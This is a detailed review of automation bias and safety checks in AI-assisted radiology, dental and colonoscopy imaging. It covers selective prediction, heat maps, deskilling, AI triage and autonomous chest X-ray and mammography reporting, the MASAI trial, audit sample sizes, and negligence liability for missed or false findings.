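Psychologists call measures that make people think before accepting advice "cognitive forcing". *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, says such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures worked particularly badly for participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

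These results suggest that an unaided first reading protects the radiologist's search for findings better than her final decision. A department could require her to write a reason based on the image whenever she drops a finding after seeing the output. This addition seems sensible, although none of these experiments tested it. The second reading might also matter in court, and AJMC (2026) describes an experiment on how the public judges radiologists who read a scan once or twice.

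### Withholding doubtful output

Developers could also hide the outputs most likely to be wrong and ask the clinician to decide alone, a method called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous inability to breathe properly. The three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They can occur together, and each has its own standard treatment.

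Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients, using notes, test results and a chest X-ray. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either the AI's scores for all three causes or the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. The table gives results for the predictions the system would withhold.

| Measure | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
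|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatment almost back to its level without AI, but clinicians left about as many patients who needed treatment untreated when they saw a blank as when they saw a wrong score. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the blank as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm that it did not mean this.

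The comparison with "No AI" is less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups, because the cases without AI always came first. The confidence intervals are also wide. The design also favored the method, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. The system therefore withheld every wrong score and only a few correct ones. In real use, the true diagnoses would not be available to identify the wrong scores.

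Experience with similar tools may help. When the system withheld scores, false negatives rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

If dental software leaves a tooth unassessed, a message such as "not assessed, examine this tooth" would probably be safer than a blank space. Clinicians would still need the routine for catching missed findings.

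### Displaying confidence and error rates

Several researchers recommend that software show how confident it is. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues want dental products to show confidence for each part of the image, because the readers in their study became surer of their wrong answers as well as the right ones. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* makes a similar recommendation for young pathologists, but says that measuring the effect on their training would take a dedicated long-term study.

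A confidence score can also mislead. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer unless the developer has calibrated the scores to match probabilities.

Error rates can also discourage checking. Telling a dentist that one flag in three is wrong would probably encourage her to confirm flags before drilling, but telling her that only 4% of unflagged surfaces have decay might encourage her to stop looking at them. Stating the second figure as a number of misses, such as "about one overlooked lesion for every two films", might be better, but researchers would need to test whether that makes dentists search more carefully.

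### Explanations and heat maps

In the Milan experiment, heat maps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong grades, although practice may explain part of the improvement. The least experienced readers improved most. When the wrong grade came first, these readers followed it in 41.7% of cases without a heat map and 20.0% with one, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The most experienced readers still made a biased decision in about one in six of the altered cases.

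Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists judged 200 suspicious areas as benign or malignant and did better with information about how the algorithm had reached its answer. But *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study, found no significant difference in errors between groups with and without explanations. Its participants often looked at the heat map, even before the AI's suggestion, but made little use of the numerical explanations.

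The results may be mixed partly because heat maps are often inaccurate. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, describes a 2022 study that tested seven ways of producing heat maps against radiologists' marks for ten common findings on chest X-rays. All seven did worse than the radiologists. A heat map that highlights the wrong area could lead a clinician to doubt a correct flag or trust a wrong one.

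*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less work than solving the problem alone. A heat map can make checking a false alarm less work, because it directs the radiologist to a small area that she can inspect in seconds. But to check an output of "no cancer", she has to search the whole breast, just as she would without the AI. Explanations should therefore help more with false alarms than with misses, and radiologists using software prone to misses will still need to do a full search.

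### Training and records of disagreement

General warnings about AI seem to do little to reduce errors. The 2023 pilot study also tried to influence radiologists' attitudes to the software before they started, but this had no significant effect on their errors. More specific training might work better. Pesapane's team recommends teaching radiologists how AI commonly fails and discussing cases in which the radiologist and the software disagreed. Madern suggests that dentists try a product on patients they have already diagnosed, to see how well it performs with their own equipment. Both ideas are plausible, but neither source reports a controlled test of its recommendation.

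Pesapane also advises radiologists to log one line whenever they overrule the software or defer to it over their own reading. After a year, he argues, the log will show where the software fails in their department. The log could also reveal a change after an update, if one kind of disagreement suddenly becomes more common.

A log of disagreements between the clinician and the software records the false alarms she rejected and the misses she caught, but not the cancers they both overlooked. It will therefore make the software look better at finding disease than it is. The log also works only if the clinician forms her own opinion before seeing the software's output.

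A dental practice can check for misses by asking a second dentist to reread a random sample of films without seeing the software's output. At the Cyprus rate of one miss in 25 unflagged surfaces, about 20 films should contain ten misses. This is harder in breast screening. If one unflagged mammogram in 2,200 shows cancer, radiologists would have to reread about 22,000 to find ten cancers. A screening programme has to trace cancers diagnosed between rounds instead, and check what the software showed on the earlier mammograms.

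### The time these checks take

Hospitals often buy software to save time, and a complete unaided reading may cancel that saving. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) makes this objection to independent reading and to delaying the AI's output, but gives no measurements. *Who Goes First?* measured the time taken and found that a provisional decision did not lengthen the task, possibly because both groups had to interpret the image at some point, and people who had already formed an opinion needed less time to consider the output.

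Other studies found that software saved time, but it is less clear that this was a benefit. In the Amsterdam study of bitewings, readers finished 25 films an average of 12.3 minutes sooner with AI, or about 30 seconds per film, but the dentists and dental radiologists missed more lesions with it. Practice may explain some of the time saved, but Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that readers may also have trusted the surfaces the AI left unmarked and examined them less closely.

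EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports a similar result for four commercial chest X-ray products. The products saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per case, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased.

If AI saves time because clinicians search the images less, a hospital cannot keep that saving and also protect patients from missed findings. It could save time safely elsewhere, for example by having software measure lesions or draft parts of the report. Checking flags for false alarms takes less work when there are few of them, but it may also require patients to attend another appointment or receive more radiation.

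### Loss of unaided skill

Both routines depend on the clinician's ability to find and judge disease without help. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, she will overlook more of the software's misses and accept more of its false alarms, even if the software does not change.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the procedures done before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% of those done afterwards. This is a large fall, but the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI. The patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have been busier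 in the second.

A later trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The inexperienced doctors' polyp detection rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after they stopped. The rates before and after AI did not differ significantly, so the trial showed neither lasting improvement nor loss of skill. The experienced doctors' rate did not rise significantly even with AI.

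The trial included only 13 doctors and could have missed a modest loss, but it gives some reason to doubt that a fall as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found is inevitable. AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality than doctors who trained without it, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

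None of these studies involved radiologists or dentists, whose skills might fade faster or more slowly. A radiologist who reads unaided before seeing the AI's output at least keeps practising. Hospitals could also vary the arrangement, as Pranav Rajpurkar and a co-author suggest in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. In one of their examples, a trauma centre lets AI read chest X-rays first overnight but has doctors read first when residents are learning.

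A department can test for a loss of skill by having its clinicians read a similar set of images with known diagnoses each year, without AI. If their sensitivity falls, the obvious remedy is more unaided reading, while a fall in specificity may mean they need more practice with harmless findings that look like disease.

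## Scans that the system sends to fewer readers or to none

The checks described so far require a clinician to open the scan and have time to read it. Software can also determine how soon clinicians open a scan and how many of them, if any, read it. Clinicians cannot correct a miss on a scan they never see, so those patients depend on how the hospital has arranged the work.

### Moving urgent scans up the queue

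Suppose a man has a small bleed in the brain and the software fails to flag his CT scan. His scan stays in the ordinary queue, and flagged scans that arrive later go ahead of it. If four flagged scans go ahead of his and the radiologist spends ten minutes on each, he waits 40 minutes longer than he would without the software. In the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, 45 of the software's 135 flags were false alarms, so about one in three of the scans that go ahead of his would show no bleed.

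The radiologist can still find the bleed when she reaches the patient's scan, although the missing alert may make her less likely to expect a bleed. Until then, the patient's best protection is the emergency doctor, who can see him becoming drowsy and phone the radiologist.

A hospital can sort its queue with software that would be unsafe for clearing scans, because a radiologist still reads every scan in the queue. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* describes a London simulation in which sorting sharply reduced the average delay for critical and urgent films. But only 73% of the films that the software labelled normal were normal, and the other 27% were 147 abnormal films, according to the counts in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Sorting would have delayed those patients' reports, but the reports would have been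 wrong if no radiologist had read the films.

Sorting may save much time for patients whom the software flags. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, analysed more than 510,000 X-rays of bones, joints and muscles from before and after it introduced AI sorting. The average time to report an X-ray with a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours. Reports on X-rays without a fracture also became faster. Reordering a queue cannot by itself speed up both groups, because each scan that moves up pushes others down, so something else, such as staffing, probably changed between 2022 and 2025. The company also reports only one average for all fractures, which could hide long waits for those that the software missed.

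### One reader instead of two

The best evidence on removing a reader comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

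Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas for them to check after their own reading. The researchers told them to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The table combines these results with the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026). The analysis includes cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening in its count of interval cancers.

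| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
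| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Besides finding more cancers, AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings. Chance could explain the small difference in recalls.

Suppose a woman in the AI group has a faint cancer and the software gives her mammogram a score of 3. Only one radiologist reads it, and she sees the low score before she begins. The software shows no marks at that score, so nothing prompts her to look again. She can refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists, but will do so only if something worries her. If the radiologist clears the mammogram, the next chance to find the cancer comes when the woman notices a lump or returns for screening, usually 18 months to two years later.

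Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores to create a "beneficial bias". They wanted radiologists to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and overlook fewer cancers in women with high scores. A similar influence may have led the readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study to miss cancers that had no prompt. MASAI tested whether the whole arrangement, including the scores' influence on radiologists, does more good than harm across a screening programme.

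Despite the instruction, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of risk, so they were still rejecting most of the software's strongest warnings. The trial's recall figures cannot show whether they judged as independently when a score was low.

### Why interval cancers are the test of misses

Further tests usually reveal a false alarm within weeks, but a screening programme learns about many missed cancers only when they appear as interval cancers. It can therefore report more cancers found, fewer readings and steady recalls without knowing how many cancers it missed. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, explains in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers.

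The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which would mean about three extra cases per 10,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it passed narrowly. The trial gives good evidence that removing nearly half the readings did not make misses much more common, but it does not establish Lund University's claim of "fewer missed cancer cases".

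The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity is a weaker measure of missed cancers. In this trial, it was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening-detected and interval cancers. If the AI group had kept its 82 interval cancers but found only 262 cancers at screening, as the other group did, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%. Fewer interval cancers account for only about 2.4 of the 6.7 percentage points. The rest comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which may have been harmless.

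The types of cancer found are partly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Radiologists found 68 in-situ cancers with AI and 45 without, but only three in each group were lowest-grade DCIS. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

Interval cancers are an imperfect count of misses, because some were too small to see at screening or had not yet formed. The count also excludes some cancers that the radiologist overlooked. A slow-growing one may cause no symptoms before the next round, and detecting it then will count as a success for screening.

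One group of women could also do worse even if the total stays steady. Radiologists in MASAI found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without. Chance could explain this difference too, but lobular cancers are often hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely than most to appear between screening rounds. Programmes that adopt the method should therefore track them separately.

### Screening outside a randomised trial

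The strongest other evidence from routine screening is PRAIM, a study of Germany's national programme. It was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, it covered 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Of the biopsies they ordered, 64.5% showed cancer with AI and 59.2% without.

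PRAIM's size and ordinary setting are strengths, but the researchers did not randomise the women, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. These figures include cancers found at screening but not interval cancers. Since the German programme requires two radiologists to read every mammogram, PRAIM provides little evidence on whether a programme can safely remove one of them.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, addressed that question more directly. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. AI alone detected 2% fewer, which could be due to chance. The radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading, so a low score could not narrow their search as it might have in MASAI. But two radiologists also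 read every woman's scans, so the study cannot show how many interval cancers there would be if a programme used only one.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each scan.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Most research on reporting scans without a radiologist concerns normal chest X-rays. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, tested a commercial product on X-rays from four hospitals in Denmark. The product cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 28%, according to Radiology Today, and detected 99.1% of the abnormal ones. The cleared X-rays made up only 7.8% of the total, because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays.

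Plesner led a second study, of 1,961 patients, which compared several thresholds for a different use of AI. The study counted a film as normal if it showed nothing clinically significant. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* gives the results as percentages, which the table converts into approximate numbers of films.

| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | Normal films cleared, out of 730 | Abnormal films missed, out of 1,231 |
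|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% would clear 165 more normal films and miss 11 more abnormal ones. Lowering it further to 98.0% would clear only another 41 and miss another 13, which looks like a poor trade-off.

The researchers also compared how serious the misses were. They set the software to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' original reports, 87.2%, so that both missed the same number of abnormal films. A chest radiologist graded each miss without knowing whether the software or the report had made it. He called a miss critical if, for example, he would have phoned the referring doctor immediately. The critical-miss rate was 2.2% for the software and 1.1% for the reports, according to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray*.

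At equal sensitivity, the software's misses were more serious. Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's clinical situation into account, which the software does not do. But according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), at a sensitivity of 98% or more the software missed so few abnormal films that it also had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. Plesner concludes that software must be more sensitive than radiologists before it reports normal films on its own. He also wants a prospective test before hospitals use it widely.

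*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective test of another product, in which the software did not affect care. Over 12 months at five NHS sites, the software analysed 63,083 films and called 12,422 of them normal. Expert review found 31 clinically significant misses, or about 1 in 400 of the films called normal, which were the only ones that could go unread. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05%, which is a share of all the films analysed.

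Radiologists miss findings too. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used AI to check the reports on 25,104 films. An outside radiologist reviewed the disagreements and found 47 clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out, about 1 film in 530. The software's miss rate doesn't show that it is almost as safe as radiologists, because it comes from the films the software scored as least likely to show disease, while the radiologists' rate comes from all films. Both studies also relied on disagreements between software and radiologists, so neither counted findings that both had missed.

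*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification* nevertheless concludes that such software is ready for clinical use. Only two of its eleven studies were prospective, and the one with nearly perfect results came from the reviewers' own group. In an Indian study it covers, software cleared 99.8% of about a million films but missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones, or a third. Only 1 in 1,000 of the cleared films was abnormal, but that rate was low only because disease was so rare.

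Suppose such software clears the X-ray of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, and misses a tumour. His doctor can still order a CT scan because of his symptoms, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that this may be necessary. She could also ask a radiologist to review the X-ray, which the paper's proposed workflow allows. But a normal report makes both less likely, and if she accepts it, the next chance to find the tumour may come only when he returns with worse symptoms. A woman in breast screening has even less protection, because she usually has no symptoms for a doctor to investigate.

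### Where hospitals can use it

In the European Union, developers can already sell software that reports some normal scans without a radiologist. Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark, the EU's approval for sale, in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. In September 2026, the German company Vara announced a CE certification for breast screening, which it describes as the world's first for software that reports mammograms as normal without a radiologist. Screening programmes do not have to use it, and Vara says any introduction will follow national guidelines.

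The UK currently prohibits AI from reporting scans without a human. Nash and colleagues explain that its medical radiation rules require a human to sign the report. They also cite a Royal College of Radiologists survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

The US FDA has granted a breakthrough designation to Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports (Aidoc, 2026). The designation is meant to speed up access to a product but does not clear it for sale. A clinician would still give final approval to each report.

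### Who controls the threshold

A radiologist who reads every scan decides how suspicious a finding must be before she acts. When software sorts the scans, much of that decision passes to the developer, hospital or screening programme that sets the threshold. In the second Danish study, a manager who chose 98.0% sensitivity over 99.9% would leave about 24 more abnormal films unread. Radiologists could not correct that choice for individual patients because they would not see those films.

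The number of readers can also change unintentionally. The developer had calibrated Transpara to give about a tenth of mammograms the highest score, but in MASAI only 7.2% received it, so about 1,500 fewer women had two readers than the calibration implied. MASAI's good results already reflect this smaller share, but a programme with different equipment or patients might get a different share.

In MASAI, the software gave no score to 368 mammograms, and those it did not process went to standard double reading. Any system that clears scans needs a similar rule, so that a failed analysis never counts as a normal result.

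Vara relies on a monitoring system that sets the threshold at each site and tracks changes in equipment and daily performance. If these measurements move outside fixed limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. This should help if, for example, a new mammography machine alters the scores. But the daily measurements cannot include most missed cancers, because nobody will know about them for months or years.

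Nash and colleagues write that developers' instructions typically make the clinician responsible for every decision. They find it hard to see how that could apply when no clinician took part. This problem is also relevant to the hospital's legal duties.

### Auditing cleared scans

Hospitals normally discover some errors when radiologists disagree about a scan. If no radiologist reads the scans the system clears, hospitals can't find errors in them this way. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, but misses are so rare that the sample has to be large.

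Suppose a hospital wants to show that its software misses a significant finding in fewer than 1 in 400 cleared films, the rate in the NHS trial. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 400, the chance of finding no misses in n films would be:

(1 − 1/400)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when n is about 1,200. So if radiologists reread 1,200 cleared films and find no misses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 400. Software that only matched the miss rate in the NHS trial would usually fail this test, because the sample would contain three misses on average.

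Detecting that software has become worse takes more films. If an update doubled the miss rate to 1 in 200, a sample of 3,600 would contain about 18 misses instead of 9. A hospital that investigated after finding 15 or more would have a 79% chance of detecting the change and a 4% chance of a false alarm. The NHS sites cleared about 2,500 films each in a year, so an average site would have to reread every cleared film for 17 months to collect that sample. If it reread one in ten, the audit would take more than 14 years. Hospitals that use the same version and threshold should therefore combine their results.

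Even these numbers are right only if the radiologist finds every miss on rereading. She probably would not, because most of the misses in the NHS trial were subtle or overlapping lesions. If she found 80% of the misses, the sample would have to grow to about 4,500.

A small audit can still catch a gross failure. If an update caused the software to miss disease in 1 in 20 cleared films, a sample of 60 cleared films would have a 95% chance of containing at least one miss. Radiologists should read these films among their ordinary work without knowing that the software has cleared them, so that its result does not influence them. Nash and colleagues also suggest giving radiologists some normal films to maintain their sense of what normal looks like, and the audit films could serve this purpose too.

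In breast screening, where misses among cleared scans should be rarer still, programmes have to rely on interval cancers, which take years to count. MASAI enrolled its last woman in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026, by which time a programme could be using a newer version of the software. For an earlier warning, programmes could test each new version on stored mammograms from women who later had interval cancers, before using it to decide who reads new scans.

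## The clinician's and the hospital's liability for negligence

A radiologist can overlook a cancer without being negligent. To prove negligence, a patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and so caused foreseeable damage. The duty is seldom disputed, because a radiologist owes it to the patient whether reading the scan with software or by eye, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes. The dispute is usually about breach and causation.

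*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the two court decisions that set the test for breach of duty in England. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. If a radiologist searches only the areas that the software has marked, a court could reject the practice as illogical even if some of her colleagues work the same way, because all such software misses some cancers.

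*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) considers how these rules apply to AI. It is the final statement of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by one of England's most senior judges. The statement does not bind judges, but they are likely to consider it. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the taskforce expects courts to rely on experts to establish what a reasonable professional would have done in the particular task and situation. A clinician who does not adequately understand the software or properly oversee its output risks a finding of negligence.

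No court in England or the United States appears to have published a ruling on any of the three patterns of error discussed below. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, says that case law has yet to clarify the standard of care for treatment involving AI. The defence lawyer Melton reports in *The NHS, healthtech and legal risk* that patients are already claiming against NHS trusts over alleged AI failures, so rulings may come.

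Until then, professional rules matter more. Phillips (2026) points out in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that courts consider professional bodies' guidance when they assess the standard of care. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, already expects them to keep records and to tell patients when a diagnosis is uncertain. Berz applies the record-keeping duty to AI-assisted care.

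The table sets out the three patterns.

| What happened | What the patient must prove | Records likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and software both miss disease | A competent clinician would have found it, and earlier treatment would probably have changed the outcome | The original image, the software's output, and any findings the clinician wrote down before seeing it |
| Clinician dismisses a correct flag | No responsible clinician would have dismissed it, and acting on it would probably have changed the outcome | The flag and the clinician's reason for dismissing it |
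| Clinician treats a false finding | A competent clinician would not have treated on that evidence, and the treatment did harm | Images from before treatment, results of any confirming test, and notes of what the clinician told the patient |

### When the clinician and the software both miss the disease

Suppose a radiologist clears a mammogram on which the AI software placed no prompts, and a year later the woman finds a lump. The radiologist would have a weak defence in arguing that the cancer must have been hard to see because the software missed it too. People and software miss different cancers. In the eye-tracking study of NHS readers, the median reader working without AI found 10 of the 14 cancers that the software had missed. Experts would therefore have to reread the mammogram and say whether a competent radiologist would have reported the mass.

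Berz considers a similar case, in which a doctor stops investigating after software fails to flag a brain tumour. She argues that relying on a system endorsed by a clinical guideline body, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), would at first sight be reasonable. The defence weakens if the doctor ignored the instructions, used the system on a kind of patient for whom it had not been validated, or overlooked symptoms that pointed to a tumour. If the instructions for software that marks mammograms require the radiologist to complete her own review, and she skips it because the software marked nothing, she has not used the product as directed.

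A record of the radiologist's unaided first reading could help either side. If it shows that she searched the whole breast and found nothing, it supports her claim to have used her own judgement. But if it shows that she noted a suspicious mass and deleted the note when no prompt appeared, it would be strong evidence for the patient, because she had seen the cancer and the only new information was the software's failure to mark it.

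A claim can fail on causation even if the breach is clear. The patient has to show that, on the balance of probabilities, careful reading would have avoided the harm. Suppose 80 of every 100 women with her kind of cancer survive if treated promptly, and 70 survive after a year's delay. Of the 30 who die after the delay, 20 would have died anyway, so the delay caused only one death in three. If she dies, her family would probably lose a claim for her death, although she might have had a claim for needing more extensive surgery because of the delay. If the delay had cut survival to 50 in 100, it would have caused 30 of the 50 deaths, or 60%, and the claim for her death could succeed.

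### When the clinician dismisses a correct flag

False alarms greatly outnumber cancers in screening, so radiologists have to reject most flags. A patient whose radiologist rejected a correct flag therefore cannot prove negligence just by pointing to the flag. She has to show that no responsible radiologist would have rejected it after looking at that part of the image.

A software flag changes the evidence in a negligence claim, because a radiologist who dismissed a flagged cancer has to explain why she decided it was harmless. Without the software, she could say that she searched carefully and did not see it. NHS Resolution advises clinicians to record their reasons for following or overriding the software. Even a short note, such as "overlapping tissue, disappears on second view", would give her expert witnesses something to defend.

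Berz argues, as a proposal rather than settled law, that a doctor should be liable for rejecting AI advice only if three conditions hold. The use of the system must have been lawful and suitable for the patient, an authoritative body must have endorsed it, and the doctor must have been able to understand in clinical terms why the system gave the advice. A box on a mammogram partly meets the third condition because the radiologist can inspect the area inside it, but a risk score alone gives little to examine.

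Critics could point out that such limits protect a doctor who rejects very accurate advice merely because the system cannot explain it. Berz replies that average accuracy does not determine what is reasonable for an individual patient, and that a system can be better overall while putting patients with rare conditions at greater risk.

The taskforce also considers that a professional could be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use an extremely effective, reasonably priced system for finding tumours. Such a claim would be difficult today. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, 58% of UK departments used AI to help interpret images, so many radiologists still worked without it and could support the defence. An employed radiologist also seldom decides what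 software her hospital buys, so the hospital would be a more natural defendant.

### When the clinician treats a false finding

A dentist who drills a healthy premolar destroys the best evidence that it was healthy. The patient then depends on the X-ray taken before treatment, any photographs, and the dentist's notes of what she found when she opened the tooth. Experts may also disagree about the X-ray, as the two in the Cyprus study did about some surfaces. A court is unlikely to find a dentist negligent for accepting a mark that competent dentists disagree about.

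The patient has a stronger case if the mark suggested only shallow decay and the dentist drilled without any further check. The expert panel in the Amsterdam study would have restored hardly any enamel lesions, but dentists in the Berlin trial chose invasive treatment for about one in six even without AI. The dentist could therefore find others who would have done the same, and the case might depend on whether her experts could explain, as *Bolitho* requires, why drilling at once was logical when she could have monitored the tooth.

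The patient may have a separate claim over consent. Under *Montgomery* (2015), a clinician must tell patients about a treatment's material risks and alternatives. If the evidence was a doubtful mark and waiting six months was a reasonable option, a dentist who says only "you have decay and need a filling" has left out both the doubt and the option to wait. To win compensation, the patient must also show that she would have chosen to wait.

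If the dentist acted reasonably in relying on the mark, the negligence claim against her fails even though the patient lost healthy enamel. Clyde & Co expect patients in this position to consider suing the software's developer or supplier.

Overdiagnosis is even harder to litigate. If a surgeon removes a ductal carcinoma in situ that would never have spread, the diagnosis was correct, the treatment was standard, and the patient cannot prove that hers was harmless. She probably has no negligence claim against anyone unless her doctors failed to explain the uncertainty.

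### How mock jurors judged missed findings

In the United States, jurors commonly decide whether a doctor met the standard of care. Most malpractice claims settle privately or take years to reach a verdict, so researchers have used invented cases to learn how jurors might react to AI. A 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, led by Brown University psychologist Michael Bernstein, used two such cases. In one, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, 682 read about a missed chest abnormality that led to delayed treatment and death.

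The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In the first, the radiologist had no AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or also missed it, and participants either did or did not learn how often the AI was wrong. The table gives results for the brain bleed, mostly from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

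| Version of the brain-bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. Learning the AI's error rate made them more lenient towards a radiologist who contradicted the AI when it was correct, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

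A correct flag therefore hurt the radiologist in the brain-bleed case by about 17 percentage points, while a miss by the software helped her by only about 6. Disclosing the software's false omission rate had a surprisingly large effect. A high rate should make the radiologist's excuse less convincing, because if software often misses bleeds, its failure to flag this one is weaker evidence that the bleed was hard to see. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI gets everything right and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that it doesn't. Participants who thought the rate sounded low might also have concluded that this bleed was unusually difficult to see. A radiologist using error rates in her defence would need figures for the software version and threshold her hospital was using.

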